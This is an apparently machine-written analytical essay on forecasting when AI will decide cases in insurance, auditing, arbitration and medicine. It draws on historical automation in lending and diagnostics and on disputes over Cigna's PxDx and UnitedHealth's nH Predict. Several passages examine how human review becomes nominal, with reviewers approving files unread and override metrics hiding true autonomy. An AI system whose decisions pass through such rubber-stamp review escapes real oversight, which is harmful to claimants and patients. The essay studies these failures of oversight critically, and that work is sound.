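# Forecasting when AI will make decisions in arbitration, auditing, insurance claims and medicine

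## What counts as AI making the decision, and how could an observer tell?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft documents and recommend outcomes in arbitration, auditing, insurance claims and medicine, where professionals have long made the final decisions. Those decisions matter a great deal to people outside the professions, and in some places an AI system's output already takes effect without anyone looking at the case. Forecasters must define AI "deciding" before they can predict when this will become normal, because the word covers several quite different arrangements.

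The four fields differ in who signs the decision and what someone unhappy with it can do. In arbitration, a private alternative to court, an arbitrator rules on a dispute and signs an award. The loser can challenge it in court, but usually only on narrow grounds such as unfair procedure. In an audit, an outside accounting firm signs an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material error. Nobody has a formal right to appeal the opinion, though the company can change auditors and investors can sue. In insurance, the insurer decides whether to pay a claim and how much. An employee signs off, or often a doctor working for the insurer if the question is medical, and the policyholder can appeal to the insurer and then to an outside body such as a court. In medicine, a licensed clinician chooses a treatment and signs the order. The patient can refuse it, ask another doctor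 or sue after an injury, but has no legal right of appeal.

### One claim, handled four ways

Suppose hail dents a parked car, and the owner sends the insurer photographs and a repair quote for $2,400. The insurer could use AI on this claim at any of four delegation levels:

1. The AI summarizes the photographs, looks up the policy terms and drafts a letter. An adjuster, the employee who assesses claims, works out the payment herself.
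2. The AI recommends paying $2,100. An adjuster opens every file, and no money moves until she accepts the figure or changes it.
3. The AI pays the $2,100 within minutes. People look at a sample of files, and at files that the AI refers to them, perhaps because there is rust in a dent that the owner dates to yesterday.
4. The AI pays, or refuses to pay, and a person opens the file only if the owner objects.

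At level 1, the AI helps with drafting. The substantive decision, meaning the act that settles the claim, passes from the person to the AI between levels 2 and 3. The insurer starts the checking at level 3, but the customer has to start it at level 4. An owner whom the AI overpays will not appeal, and one whom it underpays by $100 may not bother, so many errors at level 4 are never reported to anyone who could count them.

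The same software could run at all four levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. It describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work under five arrangements named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This scale does not fit the hail claim neatly, because the car's owner, who has the most at stake, is not the system's user. But the paper's main argument, that autonomy is a design choice, still applies. A very capable system that has to ask before each action has little autonomy.

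Official bodies use their own scales, which don't match one another well. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, has drafted a questionnaire for examining insurers, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. It defines "support" as AI that provides information without suggesting a decision (level 1), "augmentation" as AI that suggests an answer to a human decision-maker (level 2), and "automation" as AI that involves no human intervention, which combines levels 3 and 4.

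The vocabulary is more misleading in medicine, where AI called "autonomous" may be unable to do anything until a doctor acts. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American doctors use for billing, and an appendix to them classifies AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. In the short definitions of AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, which predate a 2026 revision, the lowest grade of "autonomous" AI offers a diagnosis or treatment option that a physician must act on before anything happens, which is delegation level 2. Only the highest grade lets treatment go ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it. The 2026 revision sharpened the definitions but kept the structure, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The current text of AMA's *CPT Appendix S* adds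 that physicians should oversee the highest grade, typically over several interventions, which is close to level 3.

### Who signs, and whose judgment settles it

At level 2 the adjuster signs the decision, but she may not be the one making it. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal (the boss) can always overrule an agent (the subordinate), who looks into the options and proposes one. If the principal has informed herself, she picks whichever option she prefers. If she knows too little, she approves the proposal for fear of choosing something worse, and the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

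Put the adjuster in the principal's place and the AI in the agent's. Let $E$ be the probability that she learns enough about a claim to judge it herself, $e$ the probability that the AI has a well-founded proposal, and $B$ the value to her of the best outcome. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, stand for how far the AI's preferred outcome serves her purposes, so that accepting it is worth $\alpha B$ on average. If attention costs her $g(E)$, her payoff is

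$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

With probability $E$ she gets the full $B$; otherwise she gets whatever the AI's proposal is worth. She does best to raise $E$ until a little more attention costs as much as it gains:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

The left side shrinks as $\alpha$ and $e$ rise, so the better the AI gets, the less a sensible adjuster reads. She can lose real authority even if the procedure manual doesn't change and she isn't lazy.

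Heavy workloads and short deadlines also reduce how closely a principal checks each file. For a principal with $m$ subordinates, the right side becomes $g'(mE)$, so each additional subordinate lowers the attention that any one file gets. Aghion and Tirole show that when a decision is urgent, the principal makes only a cursory check, and she approves without looking at all if the agent's interests are close enough to hers.

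The principal's half of Aghion and Tirole's model applies to a claims system much better than the agent's half. Their agent is a person with private interests who works harder when the boss interferes less, and nothing in a claims system obviously corresponds to that. A system can also gain real authority in a way that depends less on the adjuster's attention. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support, points out that a system can do this by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though managers keep the sign-off. For example, an adjuster whose screen offers $2,000, $2,100 or refusal may never think about the $2,400 in the quote.

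Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's deliberate choice to leave small matters to subordinates and step in on important ones. Delegation level 3, properly run, involves that deliberate choice. Rubber-stamping at level 2 can transfer just as much real authority, but nobody chose to transfer it and the paperwork records a human decision. Human approval without real examination of the case is called nominal review. The best-known allegation of it concerns the US health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly signed denials in bulk.

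*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) is about research teams, but it gives a usable test. Approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Showing explanations or confidence scores does not meet the test by itself, since these have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

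### What the numbers can hide

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims. Its AI pays 700 itself and escalates the other 300, meaning it refers them to reviewers with a recommendation for each. The reviewers change 50 of the recommendations. The autonomy share is the fraction of all cases whose outcome takes effect without a person examining that case, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The override rate is the fraction of AI recommendations that reviewers change, here 50 out of 300, or about 17%.

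Both figures assume that the reviewers read all 300 files. Suppose they read only 100, find the AI wrong in half of them, change those 50, and click "approve" on the other 200 without reading them. The insurer's records would still show 70% and 17%, but a person would have examined only 100 of the 1,000 claims. If the AI was wrong equally often in the 200 unread files, 100 bad recommendations would have gone through. If the reviewers approve all 300 files without reading them, the reported autonomy share stays at 70% although the true share is 100%. The override rate falls to zero, which the insurer can present as proof of accuracy.

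| What reviewers do with the 300 referred claims | Reported autonomy share | Override rate | True autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 300, change 50 | 70% | 17% | 70% |
| Read 100, change 50, approve 200 unread | 70% | 17% | 90% |
| Approve all 300 unread | 70% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the AI always makes a recommendation, reviewers are informed in a share $E$ of cases and correct every error they find, and $\alpha$ is now the share of recommendations that an informed reviewer would accept (a special case of Aghion and Tirole's model). The override rate is then $E(1-\alpha)$. Attentive reviewers checking a fairly good system ($E = 1$, $\alpha = 5/6$) override 17% of recommendations, and so do inattentive reviewers checking a poor one ($E = 1/3$, $\alpha = 1/2$). To tell these cases apart, an observer needs evidence about $E$, such as the minutes reviewers spend on each file or how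 often they ask for more documents. The best evidence is a test in which the insurer adds claims with known errors to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch.

Very little public data comes close to this. Under the NAIC draft, insurers would report how many AI systems and models they run in each part of the business, but not how many claims those systems settle. They would also label a high-risk model "automate", "augment" or "support", although the system in the example would automate 700 claims and augment 300. An earlier survey of 93 US health insurers, reported in Humphreys (2025), *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, has the same gap. For individual plans, 52 of the insurers named AI in connection with approving prior authorizations (an insurer's approval of a treatment before a patient gets it) and 9 in connection with denying them.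 Those counts seem to include companies that were only planning or exploring such use. Even if they did not, an insurer whose AI settles 1% of requests would count the same as one whose AI settles 90%.

Insurers offer reassurance instead. At a regulators' meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best said that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop (NAIC 2026, draft minutes). He hears most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He proposed that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process, and said that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question the AI's output. Asking for an example is a sensible minimum but a weak test, because the insurer with 200 unread files could produce 50 examples.

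### Three dates and a checkable forecast

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast could go wrong by confusing three dates. The capability date is when AI can do the task about as well as the people who do it now. The permission date is when the law, a regulator or the organization's own policy lets the AI's decision take effect, as Utah has done for some prescriptions in pilot programs. The majority date is when AI decides most of the cases that the rules allow it to decide.

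The dates need not fall in that order. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, and an insurer might let mediocre software pay small claims because the occasional overpayment costs less than an adjuster's time. AI could also decide most eligible cases but only a small share of all cases. If an insurer lets AI settle only glass damage, which makes up 100 of its 1,000 claims, and AI decides 90 of those, the autonomy share is 9%.

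One well-known prediction doesn't clearly separate these dates. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", which is a claim about capability. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as adding that most tasks of professionals such as lawyers and accountants would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". That sounds like the majority date, and he did not mention permission. Professional practice at the time was far from automated in either sense. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were still experimenting with AI on targeted tasks such as document review.

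When the 18 months in Suleyman's forecast end in August 2027, readers could disagree about whether he was right, because AI systems might match accountants on tests of accounting tasks while accounting firms still sign every audit opinion. To prevent that disagreement, a forecast has to specify a decision, a place, a delegation level and a date, and if it uses "most", it has to specify most of what. A version for auditors might read: "By 31 August 2027, in more than half of the annual audits of companies listed in the United States, AI will settle the conclusion on trade receivables (money customers owe the company) at delegation level 3, meaning that its conclusion stands and auditors examine only samples and the balances it refers to them."

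That claim is much narrower than Suleyman's, and he might well say he meant something else. But a forecaster can put a probability on it, and it will turn out true or false. Checking it would still require some access to audit firms, because they keep their working files confidential and an auditor's initials can appear on a file the auditor never read.

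## How long did earlier transfers of expert decisions to machines take?

Machines could do part of the judging for lenders, heart specialists, radiologists and laboratory technicians long before today's AI. Enough evidence survives to date, at least roughly, when the machines in each field became capable, were permitted and reached majority use. The speeds differ greatly. US mortgage lenders went from a pilot program to majority use of automated approval software in about six years. Researchers began automating the reading of heart tracings in 1957, and doctors still confirm the computer's readings.

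### Lending

Credit scoring is the oldest case. Lenders fit a formula to past loans and use it to score new applicants, and the score decides the application. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) dates the first use to the late 1950s, at large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and credit card issuers had scoring systems, which the Board defines as systems that make the credit decision mechanically. It therefore took roughly twenty years to go from first use to use by most of these large lenders, although the report counts lenders, not applications.

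No regulator had to approve credit scoring, because a store that lends its own money can use a formula to choose its customers. Regulation B, an anti-discrimination rule, restricted the grounds on which lenders could refuse credit, including race and sex, but still let them use formulas. Willi's *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument* dates the rule to 1977. Scoring was also economical at scale, because a system is expensive to build but costs little more to run on a few million applications than on a few hundred.

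*What's the point of credit scoring?* (Mester, 1997) described scoring as only then becoming more common in mortgage lending, though consumer lenders already used it widely. Many mortgage lenders doubted that a credit score could predict default on a loan secured by a house. In their first attempts at automation, programmers instead wrote down the rules that underwriters, the employees who judge loan applications, seemed to follow. Countrywide, a large lender, began work on such a system in 1991 and rolled it out in 1993, mainly to handle more loans per employee.

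These systems turned out to be a dead end, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. Underwriters relied on intuition in marginal cases, and that intuition was hard to put into code. It was also poor, because mortgage defaults are rare and a single underwriter seldom sees enough of them to learn which combinations of risks matter. A program that copies an underwriter's judgment has the same gap in knowledge.

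Freddie Mac instead built its scorecard from records of which loans had gone bad. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac's test of the scorecard is the best evidence in any of these histories. Some time after 1994, it bought about 1,000 loans from one lender, and its quality-control investigators judged that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours, using a one-page worksheet that added and subtracted points for such things as the down payment and the borrower's credit score. Underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. Each method passed about half of the loans, but they passed substantially different sets of loans.

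Freddie Mac then followed the loans for three years. Loans that had failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that had passed, and fell 30 days behind on payments nine times as often. Loans that the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved.

The sample included only loans that a lender had already approved, and Freddie Mac was testing its own tool. But those limits don't easily explain why a six-month review sorted loans about as well as chance. Foote and colleagues also report how later software did on the same loans. The 1995 version accepted 44.8% of them, and the accepted loans fell 90 days behind at about a fifth of the rate for the whole sample. The 2000 version accepted more than 87%, and even that group did better than the 51.6% that the underwriters had chosen.

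Freddie Mac piloted the software, called Loan Prospector, in early 1994 and released it in 1995, before the three-year results could have come in. Freddie Mac promised to buy a loan without further analysis if the software returned "accept". If it returned "caution", an underwriter had to review the file by hand before Freddie Mac would buy the loan. The software could therefore approve a loan alone but could not refuse one, which is delegation level 3 for approvals and level 2 for everything else.

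Lenders adopted automated underwriting slowly. In the first half of 1997 they put less than a quarter of eligible loans through Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025). An approval cost about $400 per loan in late 1995, and the software connected poorly with lenders' own systems. Neither company accepted the other's decisions, so a lender who wanted to compare offers had to pay twice.

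Usage jumped in 1998, when a wave of refinancing would otherwise have forced lenders to hire large numbers of underwriters. By 2000 each company reported that 56% of the loans it bought had gone through its software, and the figure settled at about 60%. By 2023 the two systems handled around two-thirds of all new US mortgages. These figures all include "caution" loans that a person then examined, so none of them is an autonomy share.

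The software cut the time between application and closing by only about four days, but it had a larger effect on how much people could borrow. Desktop Underwriter at first only automated the old manual rules, whereas Loan Prospector applied new statistical ones, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could compare the early users of each. Among Loan Prospector's users, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points relative to Desktop Underwriter's users, from an average of 22%.

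### Heart tracings

Doctors read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack, thickened heart muscle or a disturbed rhythm. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021) traces computer reading of ECGs to Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington in 1957. Glasgow Royal Infirmary had a system in routine use around 1971. The Glasgow program went on sale in the early 1980s, and most ECG machines sold today provide an interpretation along with the tracing.

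The capability date for computer ECG interpretation depends on which programs and doctors one compares. Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, gave 1,220 cases to nine programs and eight cardiologists. Doctors had established each diagnosis without using the ECG. The median program classified 69.7% of cases correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%. For heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, the programs caught 58.8% and the cardiologists 71.7%. But the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists, so 1991 is a defensible capability date for a hospital that used one of those programs.

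More than 25 years later, *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017) still called confirmation by an experienced reader essential. One reason is that many programs remained unreliable. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings with expert analysis for 526 patients and found about 39% of the automatic readings wrong.

Confirmation doesn't always catch such errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* looked at 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had diagnosed one of these rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of those errors (about 40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need. The physicians therefore changed at most 53 of the 988 diagnoses, an override rate of about 5%. The study relied on patient records,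 so it may misjudge what some physicians did.

Normal ECGs would be the natural ones for doctors to stop checking. The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research's *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* concluded that the best programs may be as accurate as people at recognizing a normal ECG. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* cites data from several settings suggesting that doctors can safely trust a computer's "normal" reading. Like Loan Prospector's "accept", such a reading settles the easy cases and leaves the rest to a person. Lending and ECG reading probably diverged largely because cardiology had no equivalent of Freddie Mac, a single large buyer that would honor the computer's decision and bear the loss when it was wrong.

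Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a correct ECG reading. Programs that encoded cardiologists' own criteria agreed better with a panel of cardiologists, while programs that used statistics agreed better with the patients' clinical diagnoses. Lenders had a clearer measure of correctness, because they could see whether a borrower fell behind on payments.

### Mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides what to do about each one. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid extra when CAD was used, and this payment did more to spread the software than its accuracy did. *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* lists higher profits from breast imaging among the factors that favored adoption, along with better detection and the time saved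 by not needing a second reader.

The evidence for better detection was mixed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. The cases included 31 cancers found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that radiologists had read as clear. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it. All 19 also recalled more healthy women for further tests with CAD, and the overall recall rate for these women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

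The study's mix of cases makes that trade-off look better than it would in a clinic, because one case in four was a cancer. If the same rates held in a screening program where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, CAD would find about half an extra cancer per 1,000 women and recall about 70 more healthy ones, or about 140 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. The real ratio would differ, since these cancers were unusually hard to spot, but it would still be worse than in the study.

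*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes a systematic review with a similar pattern, in which radiologists generally found more cancers with CAD than without it, and recalled more women. One radiologist with CAD also did about as well as two radiologists, which suggests the software could at least replace the second radiologist. But two large American studies of everyday practice, led by Joshua Fenton in 2007 and Constance Lehman in 2015, found that CAD did not improve accuracy.

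This generation of software never became able to read images alone, so it has no capability date for that task. In the 2003 study it marked 340 spots across the 120 cases but missed the cancer in 15 of the 31 women who had one. It stayed at delegation level 1 because it only marked spots for the radiologist, who still read the images.

### Cervical smears

Cytotechnologists search cells from the cervix for abnormal ones under a microscope. Most smears are normal, so the work is long and tiring, and laboratories have trouble finding staff. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a 2011 review, describes two designs for automating the search. Some machines do the first screening without cytotechnologists, and others guide them to the parts of the slide most likely to matter.

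The guided design gives the software more of the decision than its level 2 classification suggests. Under the standard protocol in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, the software picks 22 fields on the slide for the technologist to examine. If she finds all 22 normal, she can sign out a normal result (with a pathologist, in the Netherlands) without anyone having looked at the rest of the slide, so the software alone decides which cells go unseen.

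Machines have mostly done better than manual screening in comparisons. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (2020), Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues had a researcher read 1,500 archived slides both by hand and with a guided system. The system raised detection of serious abnormalities by 20% and of ambiguous, possibly harmless ones by 83%. The second increase is not entirely a benefit, because each ambiguous result can mean another appointment for the woman.

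A far larger study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, covered 700,000 women in China. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the smears that the AI had classed as normal. That high figure partly reflects how rare abnormal smears are. If 2% of women had one, a program that called every smear normal would be right 98% of the time. The study's stronger finding is that AI-assisted reading detected more precancerous changes than manual reading, with little increase in false alarms.

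Despite such results, Dutch laboratories have used computer assistance for only about 10–20% of their cytology since July 2023. Dutch screening begins with a test for high-risk human papillomavirus, the virus behind most cervical cancers, and only women who test positive have their cells examined. Computer assistance is worthwhile at large volumes, and the virus test has eliminated most of the cell examinations. Another technology can make an expert's decision unnecessary, and the machine built to imitate the expert then never comes to make most of those decisions.

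### The adoption curve, and what it measures

Economists usually describe the spread of a new technology with an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again as the remaining non-users become harder to win over. The standard form is the logistic curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the share using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, and $b$ is the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes $\ln 81 / b$, or about $4.4/b$ years.

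Zvi Griliches made the method famous in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted separate curves to the spread of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States and traced much of the difference in speed to how profitable the seed was for local farmers. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated how long countries took to adopt technologies after their invention. The lags were typically decades long, but newer technologies spread faster.

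If the ceiling for the mortgage share was 60%, and the share rose from 25% in early 1997 to 56% in 2000, then $b$ is about 0.9 and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took about five years. (The 1997 share was below 25%, so the climb was, if anything, faster.) A logistic curve can always be fitted to two points and a ceiling, so this calculation estimates the speed but doesn't test whether adoption followed a logistic curve. The estimate also depends on the ceiling, which Freddie Mac overestimated at the time. It projected that usage would settle at 80 to 85%, but usage stopped near 60%, apparently because both companies let some large lenders use other systems.

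The choice of starting point matters even more. The transfer of mortgage underwriting to machines took about six years if counted from the 1994 pilot, but around forty if counted from the first credit scores in the late 1950s. Someone forecasting AI in auditing similarly has to choose whether to count from the first audit software or from the first system that could plausibly settle a conclusion.

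Most ECG machines come with interpretation software, so sales figures would make the transfer look nearly complete, but only a small share of readings officially stand without a doctor's review. For the same reason, insurers' automatic payment of claims and autonomous eye screening need separate counts of systems sold and decisions made without human review.

### Transfers that stopped partway

Histories of automation tend to cover the attempts that worked. A first attempt can fail even when a second succeeds within a few years, as happened with the programs that copied underwriters. Credit scoring did not extend to every kind of loan. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board still regarded human judgment as the only practical way to assess multimillion-dollar loans to larger businesses, because there are few of them and each is complicated in its own way. A large commercial arbitration looks much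 more like one of those loans than like a credit card application.

Specialists' optimism about computer-aided detection (CAD) was a poor guide to its future. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the dispute over whether CAD worked in practice but argued that it would become increasingly important to radiologists. That software never replaced radiologists in reading the images.

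The table lists two types of lending, consumer credit and mortgages, separately because they moved at different speeds. Cases that have not reached the majority date are censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation ended. They belong in any reference set, because leaving them out makes handovers look faster than they are.

| Case | Machine able | Machine permitted to decide | Machine deciding most cases | Interval, able to most | Delegation level reached | Who bore the cost of errors |
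|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit scoring | Late 1950s | Late 1950s, by lenders' own choice | End of the 1970s, at most of the largest lenders | About 20 years | At least 3 | The lender |
| Mortgage underwriting | About 1994 | 1995, for approvals | About 2000, counting all loans put through the software | About 6 years | 3 for approvals, 2 otherwise | The company that bought the loan, or the lender if the loan broke the buyer's rules |
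| ECG reading | About 1991, best programs only | Not without a doctor's confirmation | Not reached | Over 30 years so far (censored) | 2 | Patients, and the doctor who confirmed |
| Mammography CAD | Not reached by this generation | Only as an aid | Not reached | None (censored) | 1 | Women recalled needlessly, and the radiologist |
| Cervical smear screening | Unclear; strong results by 2020 | Guided systems approved in the US by 2024 | Not reached in the Netherlands | Unknown (censored) | 2, with software choosing what the technologist sees; 3 for machines that screen first without her | Women whose abnormal cells nobody saw, and the laboratory |

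## How much do insurers already let AI decide?

Insurers were letting software settle claims long before the current wave of AI, and how much they leave to software depends on the step of the claim. An insurer first records the claim from photographs, bills and forms. It then checks whether the policy was in force and covers this kind of loss, works out the amount, and pays or refuses.

The difficult step in deciding a claim depends on the type of insurance. A health insurer has usually agreed prices with the hospital in advance, so it can look up the amount to pay. Its disputes with doctors are about coverage, mainly whether the patient needed the treatment (medical necessity). When hail dents a car, hardly anyone disputes that the policy covers the damage, and the owner and the insurer argue over the cost of the repair.

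### What software already settles

Health insurers have automated the most. According to surveys by America's Health Insurance Plans, the industry's trade body, software processed around three-quarters of health claims from start to finish by about 2010, and consultants now commonly quote 80% or more. Most of this software applies fixed rules to billing codes and is not AI in the current sense. It pays claims and also denies them without a doctor's review, for example when a bill is a duplicate or the treatment came after the policy lapsed.

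Insurers have consistently said that they don't use AI to deny prior authorization requests, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). That assurance doesn't cover the denials that fixed rules already produce.

Public figures for motor and home insurance are much patchier, and most come from single companies that choose what to count. Lemonade, an American insurer that began with renters' and home policies, reported when it went public in 2020 that its software settled about a third of claims without a person. After a public row in 2021 over whether its AI judged customers from their video statements, the company said that it did not let AI decline claims. Allianz's Australian business announced a more cautious system in 2025 for spoiled food claims under A$500, in which AI agents process the claim and an employee approves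 the payment. Motor insurers widely use programs that price repairs from photographs, but these programs may settle very few claims themselves.

All these rates are percentages of claims, and the claims sent to human reviewers tend to be the large ones. An insurer that automates 75% of its claims may therefore be automating far less than 75% of their total value.

### Colossus and the price of an injury

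Bodily injury claims have no price list, because part of the payment is for pain. In the 1990s, large American motor insurers, including Allstate, adopted a program called Colossus to value these claims. An adjuster entered the injuries, treatments and lasting effects from the medical records. The program gave each injury severity points and converted the total into a recommended settlement range. The adjuster then negotiated with the injured person, so Colossus is a level 2 system.

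The software converted points to dollars using the insurer's own past settlements, and the insurer chose which ones to include. Leaving out the largest settlements would lower the recommendation on every later claim, even if adjusters' judgments stayed the same. State regulators found that Allstate had set up the program inconsistently across its regions. In 2010 the company agreed to pay $10 million and to tell claimants that it might use such software. Two years later, the Consumer Federation of America argued that insurers could use these settings to systematically underpay injured people.

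An adjuster who must settle within the range the Colossus program sets has formal authority over the settlement but little real authority. Colossus can also lead an insurer to underpay a claim without denying it. If the insurer pays $9,000 on an injury worth $15,000, its records show an approval, though the claimant has lost $6,000. Rules that require a person to review denials do not cover such payments.

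### Why approvals and denials part ways

Suppose an adjuster's time costs $40 per claim, and an AI system overpays one claim in twenty by $300. Paying claims without review then saves $40 each and loses an average of $15. The insurer bears the cost of these mistakes, as Freddie Mac did when it bought loans that its software rated "accept", and a customer who is overpaid has no reason to sue.

If only money mattered, insurers would have even more reason to automate denials, because a wrong denial saves them money unless the customer contests it, and most customers don't. Insurers hold back because of lawsuits, bad publicity and laws. Some also now exclude AI errors from the liability cover they sell to other companies.

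California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known of these laws. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the matter, may refuse, delay or cut back care on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland adopted a similar rule in 2025. Other states that acted that year chose different wording:

- Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for such a denial.
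- Texas forbids them to let an automated system make one even in part.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and to exercise independent judgment.

An insurer could arguably satisfy Nebraska's wording with a doctor who clicks "deny" on everything the software lists. Arizona's wording rules that out, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long each review took. None of the five states requires a person to review approvals.

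These laws also leave gaps, because state insurance law mostly doesn't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare funds as an alternative to its own coverage. The five laws cover only health care, so they don't protect someone claiming for a dented car. A 2026 New Jersey bill addresses home, motor and flood claims.

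Insurers reply that automation is faster and cheaper. Some Medicare Advantage plans contend that AI helps with clinical decisions and cuts paperwork, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. This is a good argument for automating approvals, since the patient gets an answer the same day and nobody is worse off. It is weaker for denials, because a patient gains little from a quick refusal that nobody checked, although having a doctor review every refusal costs money that customers eventually pay in premiums.

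### When a doctor signs what software selects

Two disputes test whether a required signature means that a person made the decision. The first is over PxDx, which Cigna used to check whether a test or procedure matched the patient's diagnosis on a list of accepted pairs. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes a claim, they would have spent 10,000 hours.

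Cigna answered that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already received the care. PxDx may well not be AI, but that makes little difference to who decided. A doctor cannot open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so a list of code pairs settled these claims. On paper, the denials were at level 2. If the reported times are right, they were in effect at level 4, because only an appeal would lead a person to look at the case. The reporters found that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by Cigna members go ahead.

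The second dispute is about UnitedHealth's nH Predict software, which estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. The families of two patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, as Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. They allege that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older members of its Medicare Advantage plans. The class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps to plan care, and that its physicians decide coverage by Medicare's criteria.

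The plaintiffs' most repeated figure is a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both numbers are right, then of every 10,000 people denied care, 20 appeal, 18 of them win, and nobody reviews the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could still be high, because many of these patients are too ill to appeal.

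Members of Congress have made the same mistake. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026) cites a federal inspector general's 2018 report for the claim that 75% of denied requests in Medicare Advantage were overturned on appeal. The inspector general's figure was 75% of appealed denials, and people appealed only about 1% of denials.

In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, holding that Medicare law displaced them, but it let the breach of contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's coverage rules. According to Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth has since had to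 hand over internal information. Potter is a former Cigna executive and a prominent critic of the industry. The court has not yet ruled on whether staff or software made the denials, but its 2025 ruling suggests that members may be able to sue other insurers over written assurances that a person decides.

### WISeR: Medicare pays companies to review with AI

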